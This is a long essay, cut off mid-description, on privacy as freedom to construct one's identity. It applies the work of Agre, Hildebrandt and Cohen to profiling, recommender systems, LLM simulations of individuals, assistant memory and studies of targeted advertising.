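# Privacy as Freedom to Construct One's Identity, Applied to Profiling and Recommender Systems

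## What does it mean to define privacy by the construction of identity?

The identity-construction conception of privacy is the view that privacy is freedom from unreasonable constraints on building one's own identity. The definition comes from Philip Agre's introduction to *Technology and Privacy: The New Landscape* (MIT Press, 1997), a collection of essays he edited with Marc Rotenberg. European legal scholars took it up in the following decade, mostly in work on profiling, the automated use of data to infer or predict things about a person. They wanted to explain what is wrong with treating people according to such inferences, even when nobody has uncovered a secret.

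Agre defined the right to privacy as "the freedom from unreasonable constraints on the construction ...". In the same sentence, he claimed that people who control the information about themselves thereby control "an aspect of the identity one projects to the world". This second claim explains why information matters to his definition. Someone who keeps her religion from her employer, or shows her holiday photographs only to old friends, is deciding how she will appear to each of them. But her identity also includes the interests, convictions and loyalties she forms, and other people can hamper her in forming them without learning anything new about her. The legal scholar Rouvroy (2008), in *Privacy, Data Protection, and the Unprecedented Challenges of Ambient Intelligence*, quotes Agre's whole sentence and distinguishes these two aspects of identity. She treats the right to privacy and data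 protection law (the rules on how organisations may handle personal data) as separate legal instruments that depend on each other and together serve both aspects.

Agre (1997) put it differently when he announced *Technology and Privacy* online that November. He described privacy as the "capacity to negotiate social relationships", which people exercise by controlling who has access to information about them. A reviewer for the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, saw the same phrase on the dust jacket and called it "a far cry" from the older idea of a right to be let alone. The definition in the introduction does not mention information, but both versions treat privacy as a matter of life among other people, of which withdrawal is only one part. In *The Architecture of Identity*, a talk at Stanford, Agre (1998) complained that the traditional analysis offered only complete identification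 and complete anonymity. He wanted a fuller account of identity as people already practise it, face to face and through computers. For example, a man fits neither option if his doctor knows his full name, his chess opponents know a nickname and his greengrocer knows only his face.

### Two older perspectives

Privacy has no single agreed meaning in ordinary speech, philosophy or law, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014), a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Amsterdam, distinguishes three perspectives on privacy: limited access, control over personal information, and identity construction. Zuiderveen Borgesius borrowed this scheme from the privacy researcher Seda Gürses to describe how behavioural targeting affects privacy. Behavioural targeting means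 monitoring what people do online in order to show them individually chosen advertisements. He stresses that the perspectives overlap and does not argue that any of them is the best.

Limited access is the oldest of the three. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy, in part because of the new Kodak camera. Until then a sitter had to keep still for a photograph and so had to cooperate. Now a photographer could take the picture unnoticed. Ruth Gavison later gave the perspective a more exact form: privacy concerns how far others know us, how far they have physical access to us, and how much of their attention falls on us. This suits paparazzi and telemarketers very well. Its main weakness, for the present purpose, is that it is too narrow. People constantly tell others things about themselves, and want to, and still expect some restraint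 in what happens next. Private matters are often not secret either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of medical data, which many people in a health system know and which remain private all the same. (In another respect the perspective is too wide. As Anita Allen remarked, if privacy is being let alone, a punch in the nose violates it.)

The control perspective dates from the late 1960s, when state agencies and large companies began to keep their records on computers. Alan Westin, in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), defined privacy as the claim of individuals, groups and institutions "to determine for themselves" when, how and how far others learn about them (quoted in Nockleby, *Privacy*). The definition arose from a fear that decisions about people would be made in secret. A 1972 UNESCO report warned that computer records could be used to judge a person secretly and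 without appeal, and that people would think the judgement infallible because it came from a machine. Westin's idea later shaped European data protection law, and it is close to the right to informational self-determination that the German constitutional court recognised in 1983.

Defining privacy as control works poorly in practice because lawmakers tend to turn control into consent, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many people click "I agree" to any statement a website shows them. Taken literally, the definition also promises too much, since no tax office could work if taxpayers had full control over their data. The American legal scholar Paul Schwartz raised a deeper problem. The control perspective assumes that a person already knows her own mind when she decides what to reveal, but the processing of personal data helps shape what she wants and decides. The identity construction perspective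 focuses on this influence.

### Profiles, recommender systems and two senses of identity

A profile is a set of recorded and inferred attributes that a system uses to represent a person or a group. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, someone often visits websites about cars and football, and an advertising firm classifies the visitor as a male sports enthusiast. The firm recorded the visits but inferred the visitor's sex and interest in sports. If the visitor then books a flight to Amsterdam, the firm may show an advertisement for tickets to see Ajax, the local club.

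Profiling means producing and applying such attributes. Rouvroy describes the usual technique, data mining, as a search for statistical correlations, with a margin of error, between things one can observe. These correlations can then be used to predict things one cannot observe directly. The margin of error can be very large. A model might predict that visitors to four particular websites have a 0.5 per cent chance of clicking on an advertisement for some product. About 199 of every 200 such visitors would not click, but the advertiser may still find the model worth paying for.

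A recommender system is software that selects and orders items such as posts, videos or products for each user. For example, an online bookshop may suggest titles based on a customer's earlier purchases, and many customers like this. A profile is only a description of a person in a database until a recommender system uses it to help choose what she sees next. The system then affects some of the material from which she forms her tastes and opinions.

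The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur distinguished between idem and ipse identity. Idem identity (from the Latin for "same") is identity seen from outside, as a set of attributes such as age, occupation, voting record and favourite music. Ipse identity (from the Latin for "self") is identity as a person lives it from the first-person point of view, for example as the one who made a promise yesterday and has to decide today whether to keep it. FIDIS, a European research network on identity in the information society, drew much the same distinction between third-person and first-person perspectives. Every profile describes part of a person's idem identity, but it is less clear whether any such description could capture a self. In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal philosopher Hildebrandt (2019) argues that human identity is indeterminate and that the law should protect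 people against overdetermination by machine inferences. By overdetermination, she means defining people in ways that leave them too little room to be otherwise.

### One feed, three accounts of the wrong

Zuiderveen Borgesius gives an example that separates the perspectives well. A website infers from a visitor's profile that she is conservative and shows her mostly conservative content. To make the case hard, suppose that she has accepted tracking and disclosed nothing secret. She reads about small-business taxes, hunting and local history, and would tell anyone who asked. Software makes the inference from this reading and selects her content, and no employee ever looks at her record.

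On the limited-access perspective it is difficult to find any wrong, since nobody has broken into anything or disturbed her. A defender of the perspective can answer that the inference itself is a form of access, because the company now holds a belief about her politics that did not come from her, and in Gavison's terms others know her better. This is fair, but it depends on the inference being true. If she is in fact a social democrat who likes hunting, the company has learned nothing about her politics, yet her feed still tilts to the right. Some writers would go further and deny that there is any interference with privacy when no human sees the data.

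For someone who thinks of privacy as control, everything depends on her consent. On a simple reading, she agreed to tracking, so there is no violation. On a stricter reading, she can object that she accepted only the collection of her clicks, perhaps by reflex, and never agreed that a company could guess her politics from them or use that guess to choose her news. This is a strong objection to much actual practice, and a website could address it with a clear notice and a separate choice about political personalisation. Suppose the website provides both, and she reads the notice carefully and agrees because she wants relevant news. She then has as much control over her data as one could ask for. What the feed does to her outlook over the next five years is no longer a privacy question, unless the control theorist widens "control" to cover influence on the person as well as the use of her information.

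Under the identity-construction conception of privacy, the wrong lies in how a website selects a user's feed. Her political outlook is part of who she is becoming, and the website narrows the range of arguments she meets because of a label she has not seen. This complaint holds even if the label is accurate and nothing about her was secret. Her consent may affect whether the constraint is reasonable, but she is still constrained.

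Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that such personalisation might influence her views without her being aware of it, and so could constrain the construction of her identity, possibly unreasonably. He is right to hedge on both the influence and whether it is unreasonable. Whether a slanted feed changes anyone's politics is an empirical question that the example cannot settle. And a subscriber to a conservative newspaper gets news at least as one-sided, yet nobody calls that an invasion of privacy. The difference, if there is one, is presumably that the subscriber chose the newspaper for its slant and can see the slant on every page.

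### What the definition leaves open

Agre's definition of privacy does not explain what identity is. As Hildebrandt has pointed out, though, the word "construction" implies that identity develops and is not fixed at birth. The definition applies differently to each of Ricoeur's two senses of identity. In the idem sense, the newsreader constructs an image in the eyes of others, which a false label damages, so she needs a way to correct the label. In the ipse sense, she constructs her own sense of what she cares about, and correcting the label helps only if it also changes what she encounters.

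A person may also have several identities. In *Unity in Privacy Diversity*, a law review article on how definitions of privacy fit together, Koops and Galič propose as a working definition that privacy is "having spaces in which you can be yourselves". They use the plural deliberately, drawing on a tradition that goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied how people present different selves to different audiences. The same woman, they note, may be a patient, an employee and a mother. If that is right, a profile that merges all her roles could hamper her even if every entry is correct.

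It is also unclear what counts as a constraint. A prohibition clearly does, but the newsreader's feed prohibits nothing, since she can look up a socialist magazine whenever she likes. The conception therefore applies to recommender systems only if steering can be a constraint. Zuiderveen Borgesius reads it this way, as protection against unreasonable steering or manipulation by people or technology, including personalised advertisements. But a great many things steer people, including some that require no data about them. He mentions retouched photographs in the media, which may change how people see their own bodies, and he doubts that privacy is the best name for everything of this sort. Koops and Galič treat privacy as narrower than autonomy or self-development, because it combines the freedom to develop oneself with the freedom to manage the boundaries of one's personal sphere. On that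 view, a retouched photograph probably raises no privacy issue, since it crosses no such boundary, while a feed built on a record of someone's own reading more plausibly raises one.

Finally, most of the practical disagreement is about the word "unreasonable". Everyone builds an identity under constraints, beginning with parents and a mother tongue, and by using this word Agre accepts that most of them are not violations. Zuiderveen Borgesius observes that the conception also doesn't entitle people to lie to everyone to improve their image. Agre's definition includes no test for which constraints are reasonable. Koops and Galič suggest that the answer depends partly on the environment, since people are freer to do as they like in the bedroom than on the street. This works for physical places with settled customs, but it helps much less when someone in her own bedroom reads a feed that a company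 has arranged for her.

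## Why might a profile fail to capture a person, however accurate it is?

A social democrat whom a website has labelled a conservative can ask for a correction, but Hildebrandt's argument for the "incomputable self" is that a profile misses something about a person even if every prediction drawn from it comes true. She holds that privacy law should protect what the profile misses. In her view this is more than a small hidden core left over after a computer has worked out the rest, because people are entirely indeterminate. Their identities keep developing through dealings with other people and never reach a final form.

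### The argument for an incomputable self

The argument begins with the American philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" and the "me". When a woman thinks "I lose my temper too easily", the "I" is the one thinking and the "me" is the self she is thinking about. She can't capture the "I" by thinking about herself thinking, because that only adds to the "me", and the "I" is now the one having the new thought. Other people also shape her "me" a great deal, since she learned to see herself partly from how parents, teachers and employers treated her.

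Hildebrandt connects this with Ricoeur's idem identity (a person as others can describe her) and ipse identity (her life from the first-person point of view). These are two perspectives on one person, and each depends on the other. Idem depends on ipse because someone has to take up the outside view. Ipse depends on idem because a person has access to her own ipse only through descriptions, many of which come from others. Other people have to address her as "you" before she can form either view of herself.

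Hildebrandt thinks that other people supply much of the "me" but cannot fix it completely, because of double contingency. This sociological term refers to the mutual guessing between people who each try to anticipate what the other expects. For example, a new employee wonders whether her manager wants her to speak up in meetings. The manager guesses what she thinks he wants, and each knows that the other is guessing. If he says "feel free to contribute", he may be inviting her or only being polite. She has to interpret the remark, and she may interpret it in a way he did not foresee. Mead's example was a baseball player, who must grasp what everyone else on the field might do under the rules. Outside sport, people play several games at once, and the rules are vague and keep changing.

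The last step is natality, the political philosopher Hannah Arendt's word for the human capacity to begin something new. Every newborn has to learn from scratch, and adults partly keep this condition because they go on learning and revising what they have learned. Arendt wrote that one can therefore expect the unexpected from human beings. Hildebrandt finds surprising support in Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who remarked in a 1983 address that old programs do not learn but fade away, and that human beings do the same, as younger heads with less tangled programs replace them.

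Hildebrandt concludes that computers can compute only data about a person. Someone must first translate events into machine-readable data, and something gets lost. A hospital record may contain "pain: 7" where the patient said that it was worse than childbirth but that she could live with it. Hildebrandt also concludes that events can always be translated and computed in more than one way, so the same conduct supports several possible identities. People exercise their agency by navigating these identities, and anyone who reduces the number of identities available to them reduces that agency.

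The word "incomputable" may mislead. In computer science it describes questions for which no single algorithm can always return the correct yes or no. Hildebrandt mentions such results, along with a theorem that success on past data never guarantees success on new data. Her case doesn't rest on them, and they apply to tides and share prices as much as to people. The claim that only data are computable also applies beyond people, as she accepts. Forecasters can compute only measurements of a storm, not the storm itself, yet they predict storms rather well. The part of her argument specific to human beings is double contingency, since a storm doesn't form expectations about the forecaster.

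### Capture

Collecting data can also change the activity that the data describe. Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994) contrasts two models of threats to privacy. The surveillance model uses visual metaphors, such as Big Brother watching, and draws on the experience of secret police. The capture model uses metaphors from language and comes from applied computing, where designers reorganise human activities so that computers can track them in real time.

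Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, later described capture as a procedure with five stages. His main example is a lending library:

1. **Analysis.** A systems analyst breaks the activity down into elements, such as patrons, books, checking a book out and returning it.
2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a "grammar" that covers every permitted sequence of these actions.
3. **Imposition.** The library makes people follow the grammar, for example with a theft detector and a guard at the door.
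4. **Instrumentation.** Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at each loan.
5. **Elaboration.** The library uses the accumulated records for other purposes, which may include quality control, marketing and surveillance.

This procedure doesn't require spying on anyone. The library's records are accurate because it first arranged borrowing so that every loan would leave a record. A student who reads a whole book between the shelves doesn't appear in the records. The accuracy also takes extra work from people, who have to swipe cards, fill in forms and choose from fixed lists of terms. Agre saw a trade-off, because a system that imposes more structure can also do more.

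Designers can avoid imposing a grammar if they are willing to guess what people's behaviour means. Agre discusses an experimental public display with a camera that tracked the heads of passers-by. The system treated a glance at the screen as interest in the topic then showing. This worked well enough until people realised what was happening and asked for clearer cues about which movements had which effects. They had begun to treat their own head movements as commands. Similarly, if a video feed counts seconds of viewing as interest, a viewer who knows this may hurry past a clip she would have enjoyed, because she does not want more like it.

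Hildebrandt takes from Agre the idea that capturing data intervenes in an activity as well as recording it. So a profile may accurately predict a person's next click partly because a company has arranged her reading as a series of clicks.

### Harm from a correct inference

Hildebrandt argues that manipulation depends on how companies and officials rearrange a person's surroundings because they believe an inference, whether or not the inference is correct. One of her examples is a model trained on patient records to help doctors decide which people with pneumonia to send to hospital. The model fitted the records very closely, and it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart trouble as signs of low risk. Doctors saw at once that these conditions raise the risk. Patients who had them did well in the records because hospitals routinely admitted them, so a doctor who trusted the model might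 have sent home the people who most needed hospital care.

Unlike that model, which was right about the records but wrong about the patients, a profile can be right about the person and still do harm. Suppose an online bookshop correctly predicts that a sixteen-year-old will buy fantasy novels, and shows him nothing else. He buys them, so the predictions come true. He might have liked poetry, but the sales could not reveal this because the shop never offered him any. Hildebrandt quotes Arendt's remark that the trouble with modern behaviourism, which explains people by their observable behaviour alone, is that it "could become true". Hildebrandt fears that people who depend too much on automated decisions will learn to think in terms of the system's feedback, and that their inner lives will shrink. She offers this as a possibility and does not try to measure it.

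Accuracy still matters. The pneumonia patients would have been better off with a correct model, and the boy at least gets novels he enjoys. Her claim is plausible if it means only that using a correct profile can still cause harm.

### Agonistic machine learning

Hildebrandt does not want to ban machine learning. She starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, under which a program learns if its performance at a task, by some measure, improves with experience. Someone has to choose the task, the measure and the data that serve as experience. Mitchell also explains that a program with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying anything new, and Hildebrandt infers that bias, in the sense of prior assumptions, is unavoidable and even useful. People can still argue about which assumptions to build in and who gets to choose them.

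Hildebrandt's remedy is agonistic machine learning. The word "agonistic" comes from political theorists such as Chantal Mouffe, who regard continuing, orderly disagreement as healthy for democracy. Companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore, and make available, alternative ways of turning the same person or event into data and modelling it. The people affected would have a say in the design. Researchers would disclose their design choices, report performance on several measures, and register their plans in advance for any study that claims to confirm a hypothesis.

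Extending her example of COMPAS, software that gives American courts a score for the risk that a person will offend again, shows how this might happen. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated black people as high risk more often than white people. Suppose that two teams model the same defendant, a man of 23 with two earlier arrests. One team predicts whether the police will arrest him again for anything within two years. The police rearrested 60 of 100 earlier defendants with similar records, so this team rates him as high risk. The other team predicts whether a court will convict him of a violent offence in the same period. Courts convicted 8 of the same 100 of such an offence, so this team rates him as low risk. The ratings differ even though both teams may have calculated them correctly.

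His lawyer could also dispute the reference class, the group of similar people used to predict his behaviour. Suppose that 20 of the 100 had a steady job, as he does, and that the police rearrested 5 of them. His estimated risk of arrest falls from 60 per cent to 25 per cent. But if 30 of the 100 came from his neighbourhood and the police rearrested 24 of them, it rises to 80 per cent. A judge who saw only one of these numbers could easily take it for a fact about the man.

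Some models are still better than others. A rate based on 20 people is much less reliable than one based on 100, and some rival models will be bad. Hildebrandt distinguishes her proposal from relativism, the view that no description is truer than another. A more practical worry is that a company could comply by building two models from the same clicks with no important differences between them. The judge also still has to decide, however many models there are. Hildebrandt adds that even an accurate model whose workings everyone understands cannot justify a conviction, which has to rest on legal grounds.

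### Cohen's socially shaped self

In *What Privacy Is For* (2013), the American legal scholar Julie Cohen shares much of this worry but does not claim that anyone is incomputable. She objects to the picture of the self in most American privacy scholarship, where a person already has the capacity to choose for herself and privacy shields her from interference. Cohen replies that no such person exists, because the self has no core that precedes culture. It emerges gradually from the relationships, practices and beliefs a person is born into. These constrain her without determining her, since she can work around them, often playfully, and stumble on things she was not looking for. For Cohen, privacy is the "breathing room" in which this happens, where people manage the boundaries between themselves and others.

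Cohen calls the main threat to the room people need to construct their identities "modulation". Companies continually adjust what they monitor and what they show a person in response to her behaviour, on terms she does not control. In Cohen's view, the purpose is to produce people whose choices are predictable and profitable. While Hildebrandt objects that an accurate profile is still incomplete, Cohen's concern is that it may be accurate because businesses have been working to make people easier to predict.

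Critics of personality tests and of forecasts of reoffending usually object that these tools are flawed and discriminatory. Cohen (2019), in *Turning Privacy Inside Out*, accepts that such objections are often decisive, but asks why employers should not use the tools to choose among job applicants if the defects were fixed. In her view, anyone who still resists must be relying on beliefs about the dignity and moral worth of human beings. She thinks nobody can derive a right to privacy from first principles, and that societies have to choose to value it.

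If society shapes the self entirely, however, it is hard to say why a personalised feed distorts a person when a village or a school merely forms her. Cohen answers that the difference is one of degree, because some constraints leave very little room for critical independence. She keeps that independence as an ideal that people can approach but never fully reach. Her answer is reasonable, but it means giving up any sharp line between the self and its influences.

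### Language models that imitate particular people

Hildebrandt, writing in 2019, had in mind profiles made of clicks, likes and scores. Researchers have since used large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language, to imitate particular individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 Americans chosen to resemble the national population. An AI interviewer talked with each person for two hours about their life story and views, which yielded about 6,500 words per person. The researchers then gave a language model each person's full transcript and instructed it to answer new questions as that person would.

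Participants and their simulations answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the participants answered them again two weeks later. The simulations matched people's answers 68.85 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for random guessing. People matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues divided 68.85 by 81.25 and reported a normalised accuracy of 0.85. The simulations still got 31 answers in 100 wrong, and subtracting the rate of random guessing from both figures lowers the ratio to about 0.77, so the reported accuracy does not mean that the model had captured 85 per cent of a person.

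A model given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so much of this accuracy does not come from the interviews. In the revised abstract of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, simulations based on interviews reached 83 per cent of people's own consistency, those based on surveys 82 per cent, those based on both 86 per cent, and those based on demographic facts alone 74 per cent. The two-hour interviews therefore added about nine percentage points to the demographic score. The simulations did less well on economic games, in which people divide or invest money. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper on how well models mimic survey respondents, gives the revised normalised score for these games as 0.66.

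Another dataset, Twin-2K-500, has more information about each person, with over 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. Simulations of people built from such data are called digital twins. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins were 71.7 per cent accurate, which is about 88 per cent of the consistency people show with their own answers. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested, which are patterns in a group's choices that appear when experimenters ask a question differently. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports on twins of individual online workers, who answered questions on a seven-point scale. The twins were off by 1.22 points on average, and by 0.97 on the half of the questions where the model was confident. Someone who always answered "4" would be off by 1.71 on average if people's answers were spread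 evenly over the scale, and by less if they clustered in the middle.

A profile can have a low average error without reflecting any knowledge of the individual. If most people score near the middle on a trait, guessing "average" for everyone will rarely be far out. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes a direct test of this. Researchers gave models either text a person had written or the person's true scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, then compared the models' questionnaire answers with the person's own. In many set-ups, the models' answers stayed close to what one would guess about people in general. GPT-4, a model from 2023, was the most convincing exception, though only for certain traits, so stronger models may do better.

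Other studies support this. In one experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins and humans had nearly identical average scores (3.57 and 3.58 on one scale), but the twins differed less from one another than the humans did. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people and had them answer nine other psychological questionnaires as each person. The models reproduced very well how traits go together across people, but that is knowledge of human psychology in general. Researchers also warn in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) that simulated respondents can favour majority answers at the expense of rare ones, so a twin may well get a person's one very unusual opinion wrong.

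### What accurate prediction refutes

These results do not refute Mead's point, because a perfect set of predicted answers would still be only a very good "me". Joon Sung Park, who led the interview study, told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that a simulation is like a self-portrait but still a computational entity, and that the person portrayed should control it. However, the results leave Mead's point standing only because no evidence could count against it. The point also applies to a good biography and a family doctor's notes, so it cannot explain what is wrong with profiling in particular.

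Double contingency is easier to test, because it concerns how people respond to what others expect of them. Park and colleagues compared answers that people and simulations had given separately, so nobody was reacting to a prediction about herself. Mutual guessing makes people harder to predict, but prediction may still be possible. Suppose a friend announces the probability *p* that Maria will come to a party, and Maria, who dislikes being predictable, comes with probability 0.9 − 0.6*p*. If he announces 90 per cent, the true probability is 36 per cent, but if he announces 56.25 per cent, the true probability is also 56.25 per cent. An accurate announcement exists whenever the probability that she comes varies continuously with the probability he announces. If he announces a flat yes or no instead, Maria can always prove him wrong, provided that she hears it first.

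The evidence seems to challenge Arendt's idea of natality most. The survey results would count against it if it meant that people's attitudes can't be predicted. But people gave a different answer to nearly one question in five after only two weeks, presumably because some were careless and others had changed their minds. The researchers divide prediction accuracy by people's own consistency, which treats both as a limit on what anyone could predict, so their measure cannot identify a new beginning. Two weeks is also very short. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of personalities, notes that the interview study did not test live conversation, the judgement of people who know the person intimately, or change over a long period. Hildebrandt's point was that nobody can train a model on data from the future, and she never denied that old data can be used to predict new behaviour.

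The simulations do weaken Hildebrandt's account of what data are. She contrasts a world of text, where the ambiguity of language keeps many identities open, with a world of machine-readable data, where designers have to restore that openness on purpose. A language model works directly from a person's own account of their life, ambiguities included. But when Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy on the survey fell only from 0.85 to 0.83. Either a person's way of talking adds little to the facts they report, or a multiple-choice survey is poorly suited to measuring what it adds.

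The results also give mixed support to the claim that different computations can portray the same person very differently. Simulations built from interviews scored almost the same as those built from surveys, though the two sources are very different, and combining them helped only a little. This suggests that they mostly carry the same information, at least about survey answers. However, the twins that predicted individual answers well missed half of the behavioural effects, so how good they look depends on the test. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) separates several such measures on the same data, including how often a twin's answer matches the person's, whether differences between twins follow the differences between people, and whether a twin reproduces the pattern of one person's answers.

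Hildebrandt shows more than that people change, which companies could address by updating their profiles every night. Nightly updates would not help the defendant, who has two different risk scores on the same day. The scores differ because one predicts arrests and the other predicts violent convictions, and better data would not settle which to predict. A news website faces a similar choice when it decides whether to predict what a reader will click on or what she will be glad to have read. This part of the argument is sound, and it would hold even for someone who was perfectly predictable.

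The larger claim about incomputability adds less to the argument, because an incomplete description does not in itself wrong anyone. A swimming teacher who sorts a class by ability ignores nearly everything else about the swimmers without wronging them. People have grounds for complaint when someone uses an incomplete description to make a decision and the missing parts matter to it, as when deciding whether a man goes to prison or which political arguments a reader sees.

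## How does being profiled affect the way people see and present themselves?

A profile can affect people in three ways. They may learn of a label and adjust to it, as when a child put in the slow swimming group starts to think of herself as a poor swimmer. Others may treat them according to the label, as when other teachers see the group list and stop entering her for races. Or they may behave cautiously because a profile may exist, as when a child who knows the teacher is still deciding on groups avoids trying a stroke she hasn't mastered. Experiments have tested adjustment to labels, but only over minutes or hours. Some of the best evidence on treatment by others comes from official investigations, and some of the best evidence on caution comes from studies of government surveillance.

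### How a system makes a profile

A company that profiles its customers records what they do, compares each record with a reference class of similar people, infers an attribute, and uses it to decide what to show or offer them. An article in The Conversation gives the example of the American retailer Target, which predicted which customers were pregnant from purchases such as multivitamins, lotion and cotton balls. If 400 of 1,000 earlier customers who bought all three in one month turned out to be pregnant, the model would give the next such customer a 40 per cent chance of being pregnant, and Target would send her coupons for baby clothes. Her own record contains only ordinary shopping, so the prediction depends on what Target knows about the earlier customers.

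*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an LLM assistant's memory, which holds facts extracted from what a user wrote, from its inferences, which concern things the user never stated. In the paper's example, Alice asks ChatGPT to help her write to her manager requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her health, her job or how she gets on with her manager, but the model can make a plausible guess at all three because it has learned from a lot of text how people in different situations write such emails. That text serves as the reference class. Because nobody can list the members of that class, Alice could not object that the system had compared her with the wrong people, as a defendant's lawyer can with a risk score.

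Researchers can get a model to profile a user with a short prompt. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), they tell the model to list as many of the user's personal attributes as possible, each with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1. Anything the user stated outright gets at least 0.9, and a "very speculative but plausible" guess gets between 0.1 and 0.29. They also ask for stable, general features of the user, so the model has to judge from one conversation whether someone who wants a vegan recipe is vegan or is cooking for a vegan guest.

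ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Replika all keep such records in long-term memory unless the user opts out, and some of that memory may remain hidden from the user, according to *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a paper on auditing assistants' memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues studied 80 ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European data protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them. Only 84 memories, or 4 per cent, followed an explicit request, though the researchers searched for words such as "remember" and "store" and may have missed a few. About 28 per cent of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 per cent contained psychological information, mostly about what the user wanted. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Another model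 classified the memories. It agreed with human coders 93 per cent of the time about psychological content but only 74 per cent of the time about personal data, so the 28 per cent figure is less reliable.

Most of these memories stay close to what the user wrote. A model compared them with each user's full history and rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". This is probably true, but the user could have been choosing music for a friend.

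Inferences about character are less reliable. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier system that predicted personality traits from over 3 million job-interview transcripts, with an average correlation of 0.37, which accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between people. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three language models 555 interviews about people's recent emotional and social experiences and concluded that the models were still limited in their ability to infer personality. Research cited in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) indicates that accuracy also depends on the attribute. Today's assistants run on stronger models than these studies tested and may well do better.

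### Learning of the label

An advertisement can change how people see themselves if they think an advertiser chose it for them. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) showed this in four studies. In the first, 188 college students spent ten minutes online, planning a trip and then browsing sites of their choice. All of them saw the same advertisement for a fictitious restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some students that the advertisement was targeted at them because of their online activity, told others that it was targeted because of their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

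Students in the browsing group were more likely to say that the advertisement suggested they had sophisticated tastes in food, according to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016). They were also more willing to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Marsden's *Transparent Behavioural Targeting Boosts Ad Effectiveness by 17%* (2016) gives average scores for willingness to buy of 4.18 in the browsing group, 3.39 in the demographic group and 3.56 among students who got no explanation. Being told they were targeted by age and gender made no significant difference. Oetting points out in *How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves* that none of the students had actually been targeted, so the whole effect came from one sentence of explanation.

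Summers and colleagues argue that an advertisement chosen for a person's behaviour works as an implied social label, because she can infer that somebody drew a conclusion about what she is like from what she did. She learns nothing new about herself from an advertisement chosen because she is a woman of twenty. Group labels can also annoy people. In a later study described by UCLA Anderson Review, participants judged an advertising plan that openly targeted Black audiences less fair than a general one (6.06 against 7.11).

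The other three studies used different products. Students who thought that an advertisement for a luxury watch was based on their browsing rated themselves as more sophisticated than did students who thought it was untargeted. People who thought that an advertisement for an environmentally friendly speaker was based on their browsing saw themselves as greener, and the effect extended to donating to an environmental charity, though accounts of this result differ. According to Ohio State University's press release, these people were more likely to donate, but the researchers wrote in The Conversation that they were "more interested in donating money", and Morgan, in *Behind the label*, refers to the amount they wanted to give. The study probably measured an intention to donate.

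In the last study, the researchers presented hot chocolate as either an outdoor or an indoor drink. The outdoor label had no effect on people who had no interest in outdoor activities. Summers and colleagues conclude that a label changes self-perception only if people can plausibly connect it with their past behaviour. They also report, in a finding Oetting quotes, that an advertisement accurately aimed at someone who dislikes outdoor activities can make that person feel even less outdoorsy.

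These results suggest that profiles mostly strengthen traits people already have to some degree, so there is less reason to fear that advertisers can implant a new personality. But accuracy may not make profiling harmless, because accurate labels are the ones that affect how people see themselves. A woman who hikes twice a year may come to think of herself as an outdoor person because shops keep treating her as one, while nobody sends her anything about the choir she sometimes sings in.

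Implausible labels may have more influence outside the laboratory. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020), a master's thesis, discusses an interview study in which people looked at interests that an advertising system had wrongly assigned to them. Many tried to think of something they had done that would explain the label, rather than concluding that the system was mistaken.

Marsden prefers a simpler explanation of the restaurant study, that the caption merely reminded students of their browsing and so made related products more attractive. A reminder could also raise students' self-ratings, so the changed ratings don't settle this. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to remind people of their browsing without suggesting that anyone had drawn a conclusion from it.

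How long the effect lasts is unknown. In a passage quoted by the advertising trade magazine B&T, Summers and colleagues suggest that the new self-perceptions could also raise future sales, but this is conjecture. The effect depends on people knowing that an advertisement was targeted at them based on their behaviour. Advertisers signal this with a small blue triangle called AdChoices. Oetting cites one report that fewer than one in ten people knew what it meant and another that 37 per cent were aware of it.

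Petro's own experiment is the closest to a replication. She told students that a new system would study their Instagram data and pick advertisements for them, then deleted the data. Of the 120 students in her final sample, some saw an advertisement for a fitness app with an encouraging caption, and others saw it with a caption telling them to put the chips down and get off the couch. She told half of each group that the system had matched the advertisement to them and the other half that it was chosen at random.

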